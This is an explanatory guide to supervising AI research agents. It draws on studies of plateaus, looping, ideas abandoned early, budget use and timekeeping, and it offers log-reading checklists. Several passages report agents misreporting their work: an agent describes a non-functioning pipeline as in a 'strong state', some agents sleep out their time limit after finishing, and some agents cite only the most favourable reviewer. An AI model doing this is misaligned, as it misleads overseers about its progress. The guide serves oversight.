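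As in the channel-attention run, the setup helped narrow what the agents tried. Min and colleagues found that agents without guidance defaulted to tuning standard settings such as the learning rate, so the researchers added variables to the code for choices about data and document format. The single agents then explored those choices, but they mostly switched between the prepared options and rarely wrote anything new.

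Other people who build research loops expect the same problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general guide to building agents, describes loops that settle into adjustments as small as 0.001 in the learning rate, though it gives no counts. In *Optimizing the Optimizer* (2026), where an agent searches for faster algorithms to find stable molecular shapes, the designers set a limit specifically to prevent long bouts of hyperparameter tuning. At least one paper, *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), implies in its title that agents do more than adjust settings. It examines whether they also search among network designs, using 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam video, run over 27 days on 16 GPUs.

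### Repeating the same step

In all of these plateaus, the agent ran different experiments. An agent can also get stuck at a much finer scale, repeating the same command, rereading the same file or reapplying the same failed fix. Measurements of this repetition come from coding, web and household tasks, not machine-learning research, so the rates below are only a rough guide to what a research log will contain.

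*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a loop when the agent repeats an earlier call with the same arguments and gets the same output, so rereading the log of a finished training job is a loop, but checking a job that has since written new lines isn't. On CodeGym, a set of tasks that each take many tool calls, the small open model Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs when it could see its whole history and in 57.3% when the scaffold summarized everything beyond 4,096 tokens. That window is far smaller than a typical research agent's, but three of Google's much stronger Gemini models also looped more when the scaffold compressed their history.

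Looping runs failed more often than other runs in all six models compared. Qwen3-8B failed 85% of its looping runs and 68% of the others, while Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% and 12%. A hard task could cause both the loop and the failure, so these figures don't show how much harm the loops do. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts a step as repeated only from its third execution in the same state. By that measure, an agent repeated steps in 44 of 134 household tasks and failed 30 of those 44. It repeated steps in 64 of 100 map-reading tasks and failed 61 of them, and in 51 of 100 cooking tasks and failed 44. The other 24 runs with repeated steps succeeded. In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026), the share of repeated actions was 21% for one web agent design and 19% for another.

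Agents waste steps on misdirected repairs as well as on plain repetition. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 runs on command-line tasks by seven models, mostly from 2025, in three scaffolds. For each of the 1,184 failed runs, human annotators working from a language model's draft marked the step after which the agent never got back on course. In 15% of the failures, the agent then mostly kept repeating the same approach, for a median of 17 more steps. In 24%, it knew that something was wrong but kept repairing the wrong thing, for a median of 21 more steps. These misdirected repairs accounted for 39% of all wasted steps, against 29% for plain repetition. They are also harder to detect automatically, because each repair is a new command and plausible on its own.

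### What to look for in the log

Safdar and Saadeldin's table, Min and colleagues' campaigns and the studies of looping suggest several checks that take a supervisor a few minutes.

- **Compare the number of kept changes with luck.** By the same calculation as before, ten useless changes in a row will produce about two "improvements" and thirty will produce about three. If the agent is keeping changes at that rate and the gains are tiny, as it did after experiment 23, rerun the current champion with a different random seed before letting the agent tune it further.

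- **Sort experiments by kind as well as by setting.** In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), the prompt for one agent treats a setting as crowded once more than five of its recent trials have touched it. That is a good rule for a single setting, but it would probably never have fired during the CIFAR-10 plateau. The agent spread its tweaks over warm-up, weight decay, activation functions and many other settings, and even the number of layers per stage came up only about five times in 29 experiments. Yet 27 of the 29 changed only the configuration file.

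- **Search for rejected ideas that come back.** Experiments 19 and 36 set the network's depth to exactly the same values, and both failed. Experiments 18 and 38 made the same change to how the network cuts up its input, and both failed. The champion had changed in between, so a retry wasn't senseless, but two in one plateau suggest that the agent was running short of ideas. In Min and colleagues' campaigns, Cursor's agent often reran duplicate experiments outright.

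- **Check each plan against the next code change.** On ImageNet-1K, one note about pivoting followed by another variant of the low-rank block would have been enough to justify stepping in, several experiments before the end.

- **Tick off the directions in the brief.** Safdar and Saadeldin's brief suggested knowledge distillation (training on a larger network's outputs), curriculum training and several other routes that the agent never proposed on its own initiative, and Min and colleagues' agents ignored the techniques in theirs. An untouched item after dozens of experiments shows where the agent isn't looking.

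- **Count repeated commands, but only pointless ones.** *Wink* (2026), which draws on sessions that real developers had marked as bad, treats the same or a similar tool call three or more times in a row as a sign of a loop. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026) adds alternation between two calls, and exempts reruns of a test and commands whose output changes over time. If the scaffold blocks duplicates, count the blocked attempts too. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks with a blocker in place, about as often as without one.

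- **Measure the time since anything useful happened.** *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) counts the tool calls after the last successful edit or passing test, and calls this the unproductive tail. For a research agent, the equivalent would be the tool calls since the last experiment that finished and changed what the agent did next.

- **Watch how long a repair takes.** In Zhao and colleagues' data, successful recoveries from an error took a median of five steps and failed ones twelve. Harder errors naturally take longer, so a sixth step proves nothing. But before the point of no return, 92% of the successful runs had responded to at least one error signal, against 37% of the failed ones. If an agent is on its tenth step of a repair, look at whether any error message along the way changed its diagnosis.

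## Recognising a promising idea dropped too early

A supervisor can spot a plateau from the scores alone, but telling whether an agent rejected a good idea requires knowing how good the idea was. On a new research question hardly anyone knows that, and those most likely to are researchers who have already spent months on the same question. Kirgis and colleagues found two such groups, gave an agent each group's question, and had the researchers grade the resulting papers. The team also spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs, according to its essay on the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

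### How the study worked

The team calls its method a *shadow evaluation* because the agent works on the same question as the original authors without seeing their paper. Both papers were unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agent couldn't have found the answers online or memorized them in training.

The method addresses weaknesses in two common ways of judging research agents. Automatic scoring works only if the measure of success can be set in advance. Blind peer review can handle open questions, but it is noisy. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many machine-written papers and report only the acceptances.

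The first question, which the team calls Personas, was whether a chatbot's personality can be split into traits that a developer could control separately by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The question came from a group that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The agent had to supply a method, evidence on whether the traits are independent, and at least one test of whether they affect a behavior it hadn't trained for.

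The second, TabPFN, came from a group that included Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto. It concerned models that fill in missing labels in a table after reading some labeled rows, with no training on that table. Their accuracy can fall without warning when new rows differ from the labeled ones. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but not when the data changes harmlessly. The alarm also had to use something specific to this kind of model.

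The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising paths and helped set the budgets. Both main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw. The team extended the 120-hour deadline by 24 hours after both agents submitted drafts that their own reviewing subagent had rated below acceptance.

In earlier trial runs, the agents explored too little and committed too soon, so the team barred them from writing the paper during the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough.

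### The Personas run

The Personas agent planned to compare three methods and set aside about 42 hours for it. The first method showed some basic positive results in a quick, weak test, so the agent dropped the other two untested. It ended exploration after five hours, and the subagent enforcing the 48-hour rule approved this at the first request.

The agent also dropped its most ambitious claim, that a trait trained into a model carries over to behaviors outside the training, after an early test showed no such effect. It then used a lot of compute repeating the negative finding on models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, at about seven GPU-hours per repeat, and on a second family of models.

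Those repeats strengthen the negative finding only against the possibility that the first model was too small or unusual. David Africa, the original author who reviewed the paper, suspected the training data, which was small and which the agent had either written by hand or generated with a model. He thought this largely explained why the agent never produced *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers makes it behave badly much more widely. If the data was the problem, the same recipe would fail on bigger models too.

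Africa also listed this result among the paper's strengths. The agent had given a model the style associated with emergent misalignment without the harmful behavior, which he hadn't expected. He saw the result as partly a discovery and partly a sign of poor data. A *positive control* would help to separate the two. The agent would run the same procedure on training data already known to produce the effect. If the effect still didn't appear, the procedure would be too weak to show anything about milder traits.

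Later the agent compared its method with a rival that steers a model by adjusting its internal signals as it runs, without changing its weights. With both methods given the same training budget, the comparison overturned the paper's main claim. In the extra 24 hours, the agent tried one last new method in a serious nine-hour test on three GPUs, and the method failed decisively. If the agent had run that test on the first day, it would have had more than a hundred hours left to act on the result.

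### The TabPFN run

The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours. Although roughly 110 hours remained before the original deadline, it never revised its approach again. It changed its goal to arguing that an alarm of the requested kind couldn't exist, and wrote a paper reporting that negative result. Its subagent twice refused to approve the exploration, which delayed the official end of that phase until the second day, but the agent still committed to its main finding 40 hours ahead of its own schedule.

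Nguyen, who reviewed this paper, called the step from a few failed signals to a general impossibility "a huge leap". Under the formula Green gives for foragers, six failures and no successes still leave a 1 in 8 chance that the next approach works, and a 10 in 17 chance (59%) that at least one of the next ten does. These figures are probably too high, because approaches that all read signals from inside the same model may well fail together, but no reasonable version of the calculation gives zero.

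Nguyen also wrote that, in his experience, the signals the agent tried "indeed" don't work, so at least some of the rejections were probably correct, even though the tests were weak. The agent's clearest mistake in this run was to stop looking after fourteen hours. There is little evidence that it discarded a winning idea.

The agent's data was weak throughout. It altered real tables to imitate a shift and used naturally shifted data only in its final experiments. As a fallback, it recommended an alarm that uses only the model's predictions. On the artificial shifts, this alarm beat two published methods and scored 0.76, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but on real shifts it scored 0.60. Small or artificial tests can therefore make an idea that needs richer data look worse than it is, and one that suits the artificial setup look better. Nguyen added that the fallback was either identical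 to one published method or a part of another.

The table sets the two runs side by side.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Early decision | Ended a planned 42 hours of exploration after 5 | Rejected six approaches within 14 hours |
| Model credit spent | $1,130 of $3,000 | $1,235 of $3,000 |
| GPU credit spent | $392 of $500 | $69 of $100 |
| Verdicts of the agent's own reviewer | One reject, three weak rejects | Ten weak rejects |
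| Original author's overall score | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Most of the unspent money was model credit. The two agents used 78% and 69% of their GPU credit, so by the end they had much less room for larger experiments than you would expect from the model budget. They had far more room in the first hours, when they made the decisions that mattered. Both also left time unused. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

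Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents have a poor sense of how much they can do in an hour. Models learn from text about human work, but an agent can read and edit a paper hundreds of times in the time a person needs for a few passes.

### Boldest idea first, smallest test first

Both agents tried their boldest idea first and rejected it after a small test. Weitzman's rule often recommends starting with the boldest idea, but doing so causes trouble when ambitious ideas are especially likely to fail the tests. Suppose an agent has three ideas, all of which would work if tested properly. A bold idea often needs more data before its benefit shows, so assume the quick test passes the boldest idea 20% of the time, the middle one 50% and the most modest 80%. The agent adopts the first idea that passes.

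| Outcome | Chance with the quick test | Chance if every idea passes 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts the boldest idea | 20% | 90% |
| Adopts the middle idea | 40% | 9% |
| Adopts the most modest idea | 32% | 0.9% |
| Rejects all three | 8% | 0.1% |

With the quick test, the agent ends up with a weaker idea 72% of the time, and in 8% of cases it could write a paper reporting that three ideas failed when all three work. The log would look reasonable at every step because each rejection follows from a real result.

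An agent that dropped a promising idea too early could still recover by going back to it. Both agents made local corrections, rerunning experiments and adding checks when a reviewer complained, but neither abandoned its approach and began again. OpenClaw let them start subagents that knew nothing of the earlier failures, and they often did so for other jobs, but rarely to reopen the question. In a progress report on the Personas run, Africa wrote that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

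Other agents show similar habits. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) reports that an agent running on GPT-5 was impatient and overconfident in weak hypotheses. Kirgis and colleagues saw a version of the problem even in a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, when they asked it to improve the scaffold using logs of their trial runs. It gave too much weight to a single example and made broad changes to the rules, none of which seemed to address the basic problems.

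### Reviews that changed only the wording

Each agent had a reviewing subagent that saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. The reviewer never recommended acceptance in either run. Its score for the Personas paper rose from 3 to 4 out of 10 after the first revision and then stayed there, while the number of weaknesses it listed rose from 10 to 12, then 16, then 20. It gave the TabPFN paper 4 out of 10 in ten consecutive reviews.

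The reviewer subagent had noticed the central problem in its last review of the TabPFN paper, objecting that the failure of six hand-designed statistics didn't establish that the model's internals offer no advantage. Nguyen made nearly the same objection. The subagent also criticized the hand-picked traits in the Personas paper, as Africa did. But it listed these points among many minor ones, and the agents gave all of them similar weight.

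When a reviewer challenged the basis of a result, the agents narrowed the claim or added a caveat. These repairs were honest, and the experts acknowledged this. Nguyen praised the paper's candor about its limits but gave it the lowest possible score. Narrowing a claim takes less work than running a new experiment, and it can resolve a reviewer's objection without making the paper more useful. After ten such rounds, the TabPFN agent had a careful paper about a conclusion it had reached on the first day.

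The agents could also use outside reviewing tools. The most lenient, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports, although every other verdict was worse. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that this tool "cannot be trusted in isolation".

We can't tell from these runs how good the subagent's judgment was. It rejected two bad papers, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have done the same. Its scores were too generous, mostly weak rejects for papers that the experts rejected outright. Kirgis and colleagues think that harsher scores might have pushed the agents to change approach. That seems uncertain, because the agents had already persisted through as many as ten rejections.

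### The same error with the money spent

To test whether OpenClaw or Claude had caused these results, the team repeated the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, using the same time and model budget. They ran the model at its "ultra" setting, which coordinates several agents. An outer loop checked whether any budget had run out. If none had, another copy of the model reviewed the paper, and the loop sent the agent back to work with that review.

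This agent couldn't stop early, and it made the opposite budgeting error. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of those two days trying different hypotheses, and began to scale up a candidate solution only after using most of its model credit. That left a few hundred dollars for writing, which paid for only a couple of rounds, and the draft had badly formatted figures and no appendices.

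The agent found and used a dataset with a real-world shift, a clear improvement on the Claude run. It also registered its hypotheses and honestly reported a negative finding. But its experiments were still too small, and it made no novel contribution.

The two TabPFN runs suggest that unspent credit is a poor indicator that an agent gave up on an idea too early. One agent had 59% of its model credit left and the other had none, yet both ran tests that were too small. The runs also show that forcing an agent to use its budget won't by itself improve its tests. The GPT-5.6 agent should have reserved credit for a large test before trying ideas, because its small tests used up the credit that a large one would have required.

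### Checking a rejection in the log

These runs suggest that when the log contains only a few lines about a rejected idea, a supervisor should first check the agent's own plan. The Personas plan listed three methods, but the log showed a test of only one. Anyone could have noticed this at hour five without knowing anything about chatbot personalities. If an idea disappears from the notes without a result, the agent should have a reason for dropping it, and "another idea looked good" is a weak reason when most of the time remains.

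If the agent did test the idea, the supervisor can ask what the same test would have shown if the idea were right. A positive control, which runs the test on a known effect, answers this directly. If there is no known effect to use, the supervisor can judge roughly from the size of the dataset, the number of repeats and the source of the data. An artificial dataset is especially suspect if the agent built it in an hour and used it to reject several ideas, because a single flaw in the data could explain all the failures.

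An agent's written conclusion can also claim more than its experiment supports. For example, after six signals fail on one set of tables, the agent may write that no signal of this kind can work. If it writes this early, it may treat the question as closed for the rest of the run. Such claims are easy to find by searching the notes for words such as "impossible", "cannot" and "no advantage".

In later drafts, the sign of an idea dropped too early is that the main claim keeps getting narrower while the review score stays the same. One or two such revisions are normal. If the third review repeats the first one's main objection, the agent is probably revising the text to avoid a problem that only a new experiment could solve, and the supervisor should ask whether any early idea deserves a second, larger test.

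All of these checks can raise false alarms, and reopening every rejected idea would turn early abandonment into the other error.

### Objections to the study

The team made only five runs, two of them trials without the model's reasoning mode, and all five used the same two questions. The failures were consistent, but the runs also mostly shared a model and scaffold, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five separate studies would be. CRUX, the group behind the study, defends this style of research in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, describing such tests as small samples that often require human intervention and that researchers judge in open-ended ways, for example by reading logs. This approach suits a search for how agents fail but can't show how often they do, and these two questions may not represent more incremental research.

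The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in a particular way. Africa remarked that the Personas agent had missed the point of his own group's paper, a standard the agent could not see. Both graders are also coauthors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias but maintain that the papers were unambiguously poor, and they published the reviews so that others could disagree. Some defects, such as exceeding the nine-page limit, are not matters of taste. More importantly, the hours at which the agents dropped their ideas come from the logs and don't depend on the grader. The graders' judgment matters most for the claim that the early ideas were reasonable.

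A comparison with human papers is more favourable to agents. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian press report, describes a 12-week experiment in which nearly a thousand agents produced 936 studies. Two AI judges compared 202 of them with similar human preprints without knowing who had written which. The agents' papers scored higher for matching claims to evidence (9.32 against 7.23 out of 10) and lower for novelty (7.05 against 7.45). Agents that narrowed their claims to fit their data would produce roughly this pattern. But the judges were AI systems, and the researchers who ran the experiment observed that the agents often chose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests.

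The design also required each agent to submit a paper, with no option to report that it had nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues accept that this may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards a negative-results paper. The requirement better explains why the agent submitted that kind of paper than why it settled on the negative result on the first day, when it had until hour 120 to submit.

The agents had six days, whereas the original authors spent months and used far more computing power for their training runs. The team expects that more time would only have produced longer papers with the same flaws, because the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments and neither Claude agent used all its resources. This is a conjecture, since no run had more time. The GPT-5.6 agent ran out of model credit, so a larger budget could have helped it.

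The scaffold may be partly to blame. 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of a *Nature* news report, cites experts who thought the system had too few guardrails and that a stricter one could solve part of the problem. Before the runs, the team surveyed twelve coauthors, and eleven said that if the agents failed to make even moderate progress, a stronger scaffold would or might fix it. A software bug also forced OpenClaw to reset the agents' sessions, 14 times in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, though the team saw no sign that this changed the outcome. The Codex run makes a fault specific to OpenClaw less likely, but it doesn't rule out that both scaffolds lacked something important, and the team spent less effort adapting Codex.

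The model wasn't the strongest available either. Opus 4.8 didn't surpass Anthropic's most capable model even at release, according to its *System Card* (May 28, 2026). Kirgis and colleagues couldn't properly test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. They have announced follow-up runs on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, but no results appear to be public yet.

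In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team also raises its own views as a concern. Some of its core members are known for arguing that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely to be imminent, and a finding that agents can't do open-ended research fits that position. The team surveyed its twelve coauthors before showing them any results, published the logs and recruited people who disagreed with its core members. It would like future core teams to include "adversarial collaborators". Not all of the published findings favor the skeptics. Nine of the eleven coauthors who answered a question about likely failures expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix, but this didn't happen. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and did all the research engineering themselves.

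The coauthors also disagree about why the agents failed. Some blame a lack of creativity or judgment, some poor reasoning, and others *epistemic lock-in*, in which an early conclusion shapes how the agent reads everything after it. The cause affects what a supervisor should do. A fresh copy of the model that has never seen the early conclusion should explore more widely if lock-in is the cause, but if the model can't tell when a test is too small, the copy will run the same small tests and reject the same ideas. The agents' logs don't show which explanation is right, because the agents so rarely started over with a fresh subagent.

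## Checking how an agent uses time, tokens and compute

A scaffold can log every token, GPU-hour and minute without any help from the agent, so resource use is the easiest part of a run to check. The totals are harder to interpret, because a low total may mean that the agent gave up early or that it had nothing useful left to do. To judge a total, a supervisor needs to know what the agent could have achieved with more resources.

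### Fifteen runs against published methods

Garikaparthi and colleagues tested this on ResearchGym, a benchmark they built from five papers that leading conferences singled out in 2025. They used a language model and simple filters to cut 1,387 papers to 90, then chose the five by hand. They removed the new method from each paper's code but kept the data, the scoring scripts and the *baselines*, the older methods that the new one was meant to beat. The agent had to invent a method that beat the strongest baseline. To stop it from looking up the answer, the team blocked 160 web addresses and limited its web search to material from before October 2024.

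The five problems were teaching an image classifier new categories without losing the old ones, splitting materials-science text into tokens, matching images with captions, explaining a model's predictions on time series, and choosing which past experiences a reinforcement-learning system should train on. Each problem had one main part and several smaller ones, 39 in all.

The main agent was GPT-5 in a simple loop. The team ran it three times on each problem, giving each run one GPU, 12 hours and $10 of model credit. It beat the strongest baseline on the main part in 1 of the 15 runs. On average, it produced valid results for only 26.5% of the parts.

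Even the one success, on explaining time-series predictions, was partial, because the agent's method scored 31% above the baseline on one of the problem's two measures and 8% below it on the other. The baselines were already in the agent's folder, so submitting the best one unchanged would have done at least as well as the other 14 runs.

### Twelve more hours

Most of the gains came early, and scores typically stopped rising after about nine hours. The agent spent the later hours mainly on retries, debugging and repeats of similar experiments. To find out whether it had run out of time, the team continued the best run on each problem with another 12 hours and $10. The results did not improve.

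Garikaparthi and colleagues think the plateau is consistent with the agent losing track of its growing history. As runs went on, they saw more faulty tool calls and invented facts, and the summaries that replaced old context tended to drop important details. The extension couldn't test this explanation because the agent continued from the same history.

The extension also used the best of three runs, which is the hardest one to improve. Comparing single runs with repeated ones is a fairer test of how much a larger budget helps. As a share of the withheld method's score, a single run averaged 0.39 and the best of three averaged 0.76. Two more fresh attempts therefore nearly doubled the result, while 12 more hours on a good attempt added nothing. Repeated attempts help only when a scoring script can pick out the best one, and open-ended questions don't have such a script.

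A quick start wasn't a good sign either. The agent made its first scored attempt after 14 minutes on average on the reinforcement-learning problem, and after more than four hours on the time-series problem. Across the five problems, the longer the average delay, the higher the average score. The problems differ in many other ways, so this is only a hint, but it is a reason not to treat an early first score as evidence of efficiency.

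### One method under many names

More hours can help little if the agent spends them on versions of the same idea. Garikaparthi and colleagues compared the methods from different runs and found that most shared a template.

On the image-classifier problem, the agent produced methods called SACL, CoSiLoRA, ELoRA and RS-LoRA. All four train a small set of added weights and penalize changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier categories. The team checked more than twenty runs on this problem, and every method did the same. On the image-and-caption problem, every method was designed to make the model's predictions more confident at test time. On the tokenization problem, the agent always wrote rules to keep chemical terms from being split, whereas the original researchers had collected thousands of documents and trained on them.

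The instructions left the approach open and strongly encouraged a literature search, but the agent rarely did one. The team thinks the agent settled early on one kind of method, often because the baseline code in its folder suggested it, and then made local changes.

This helps explain the plateau but not the large differences between runs. On the image-classifier problem, accuracy averaged 31% over three runs, but the best reached 80%. All three used the same basic idea, so the differences must have come mostly from how well the agent carried it out.

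### What happened when the agent had the right idea

To separate ideas from execution, the team ran the agent again with a short hint that described the withheld method's central idea but gave no code or settings. Scores in the table are shares of the withheld method's score, and runs with no valid result count as zero in the averages.

| Problem | Average of three ordinary runs | Best of three | One run with the hint |
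|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Materials text | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Images and captions | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Time series | 0.64 | 1.07 | no valid result |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

No hinted run beat its baseline, although each hint described a method that does. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that execution limits the agent more than ideas do. The table supports that conclusion only moderately. The hinted runs scored higher on average than ordinary ones and completed 56% of the parts instead of 26.5%, so the hint may have helped, especially on the materials text. With one hinted run per problem and such large differences between runs, the experiment can't show how much.

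The reinforcement-learning run shows that poor pivoting doesn't always explain poor results. Judging by its plan, the agent understood the hint, which described a model that generates extra training experience. But its generator never produced anything, so the store of generated experience was empty at every checkpoint. Late in the run, the agent described its pipeline as being in a "strong state". The final score was 71, compared with 4,101 in the original paper.

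In that run, the agent needed to find the bug before deciding whether to persist or pivot, because it had not yet tested the idea. If it had dropped the idea because of the low score, the log would have appeared to show a rejection based on a real experiment, and a supervisor reading only the scores would have agreed with the decision. Before judging that an agent abandoned an idea too early or persisted too long, a supervisor should check that the code actually ran the method, in this case by counting the generated examples.

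Better engineering may have reduced this problem since then. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study used newer models and completed all their engineering, but still chose poor tests. In ResearchGym, GPT-5.2-Codex in Codex, with 24 hours and $20, completed 63% of the parts in single runs and averaged 0.62. As execution improves, more of the remaining failures should come from poor judgment, including about when to change approach.

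### Losing track of running jobs

The agent did worse when the team gave it a tool for starting jobs in parallel and checking on them, which should have let it get more out of the same 12 hours. Its average score fell from 0.39 to 0.13 and the share of parts it completed fell from 26.5% to 11%, again with one run per problem.

On the reinforcement-learning problem, the agent started three training jobs, took their empty logs to mean that they had failed, and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. A program can train normally for some time before it writes anything to its log, and the team reports no other sign of failure.

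An agent can also make the opposite mistake and keep waiting for a job that has stopped. In a run on the image-classifier problem, Claude Code started a training job that crashed. The job's log last changed at 12:57 p.m. The agent checked the log at least six times between 8:46 and 10:13 that evening, and the timestamp and file size were the same each time. It noticed that the timestamp hadn't changed, but decided that the output might be waiting in a buffer and that rising memory use was a sign of progress.

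Both mistakes came from judging a job by signs that don't measure progress. A busy GPU and a running process are also poor evidence, because a program stuck in a loop has both. It is better for the training script to write its step number and the time to a file at short intervals, and for the scaffold to compare each entry with the last. Garikaparthi and colleagues recommend comparing successive versions of the log, and report that simple prompt instructions didn't solve the problem.

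Watching a job also uses tokens. In another run, the agent sent more than 55 monitoring messages in a little over ten minutes about a job that had stalled at startup.

### Stopping with hours left

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent ten hours on one powerful GPU to turn a base language model, which has only learned to continue text, into one that scores well on a given test. It used four small models and seven tests on subjects such as mathematics, coding and health advice.

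Many agents stopped long before the deadline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two or three hours. At its medium reasoning setting, GPT-5.3 Codex stopped after an average of 53 minutes and scored 13.8%. At the high setting it worked for an hour and 39 minutes and scored 17.8%. The team also tried a 20-hour limit but dropped it because agents often stopped well before ten hours.

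Rank and colleagues' tests with different time limits give some idea of what difference the unused hours might have made. Agents with one hour scored about 10 to 12%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained base models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten hours, while Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five. Within each scaffold, agents that ran longer also tended to score higher, but this compares different models, and a stronger model may both work longer and score better. Longer runs weren't always better for the same model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 17.2% at its high reasoning setting, where it worked for about five and a half hours, and 19.7% at the medium setting, where it worked for about four. The gap is about the size of the variation between runs. The team suspects that the extra reasoning filled the context window and forced more compaction.

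A supervisor can test whether early stopping is the problem by telling the agent to continue. The *PostTrainBench* website lists GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 twice each, once left alone and once marked "Reprompted", meaning the team manually prompted the agent to continue whenever it stopped early. Listing these separately makes sense because the prompts supply some of the persistence that the test is meant to measure.

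However, a prompt to continue doesn't tell the agent what to try. Every agent in the published study relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, and then made new versions of its training script with different data and settings. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between three and eight or more versions per task, so an agent given extra hours may just write another version.

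Some agents instead spent too much time on one job. Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a small Google model, Gemma-3-4B, on a coding test, and started by training it on 203,178 examples. After five hours and 43 minutes, the job was 38% complete and needed nine more hours. It then timed out. The agent checked its timer, found just under four hours left, cut the data to 20,000 examples and reached 28.7%. Another round, started with 48 minutes left, raised the score to 37.3%.

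The agent recovered well from a mistake it could have avoided. The job had 25,398 steps and took about two seconds per step, so a five-minute trial would have shown that it needed about 15 hours.

### How well agents keep time

A language model receives tokens, not elapsed time (*Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, 2026), so an agent has to work out the time from its context or use a tool. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested how well current agents do this on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, including PostTrainBench. They added a sentence to each task asking the agent to work for a stated time, from about a minute to 60 hours, and timed the agent from outside.

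| Agent | Runs ending within 5% of the requested time | Typical factor by which it missed | Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 1.2 | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 1.8 | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 2.9 | 1.9 times |

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need. On the longest request for each task, it stopped early 89% of the time, typically after about 30% of the requested period. It adjusted to the requested time much better on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. On one optimization problem, it worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked for 10, 40 and 150. Most research tasks are more like this, so Fable's overall figures probably exaggerate how badly it would keep time on a research run, though it would still have stopped with more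 than half of the period left.

Changing the scaffold affected the results less than changing the model did. In a smaller test, Astra finished on time in 61% of runs in Codex and 27% in Claude Code, while Fable did so in 1% of runs in Codex and 5% in Claude Code.

An agent can run for its full time limit without working throughout. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed 158 Astra runs and found 14 in which the agent appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up. A summary of such a run would show that it used all its time, but the log would show a sleep command after the last piece of work.

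Before starting a task, agents also misjudged how long it would take, usually by guessing too high. A research agent that guesses too high may reject a full-size test because it thinks there isn't enough time. One that guesses too low, as Claude Opus 4.5 did, may start a job that can't finish in time. Timing a short trial first protects against both mistakes.

Showing an agent the time can help, but it doesn't always change what the agent does. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues (2026)*, agents negotiated against a deadline of four to six minutes. Agents that saw the remaining time at every turn did better than agents that were told only the total time at the start. But timestamps weren't enough in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind (2025)*, which tested whether agents notice that earlier information is out of date and call a tool again.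 According to Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, agents kept failing even when they could see the times.

### Telling an agent what it has left

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, studied a similar problem in agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.8 searches per question with a limit of 30 and 14.2 with a limit of 100. It usually stopped because it concluded that its answer was adequate or that it was stuck.

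The remedy was a short message after every tool call showing the agent how much of its budget it had used and how much remained, with advice on how to behave at different budget levels. With a limit of 100, this raised accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6%. The gain is small next to the variation between runs, but accuracy rose in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets. With a limit of 10, the agent with the message scored 12.8%, about the same as the agent without it at a limit of 100, and cost 31% less.

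When agents offered an answer, Liu and colleagues also tried telling them to keep going because they still had budget. This improved accuracy at first but then stopped helping. The gains lasted longer when agents could also see their remaining budget.

Web searches take seconds and tuning a neural network takes hours, so these results may not carry over to research. The agents in both of Kirgis and colleagues' main runs could also see their spending, but left more than half of their model credit unused. A budget display is still easy enough to include, but it can't show an agent which experiment to spend its budget on.

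### A checklist for each budget

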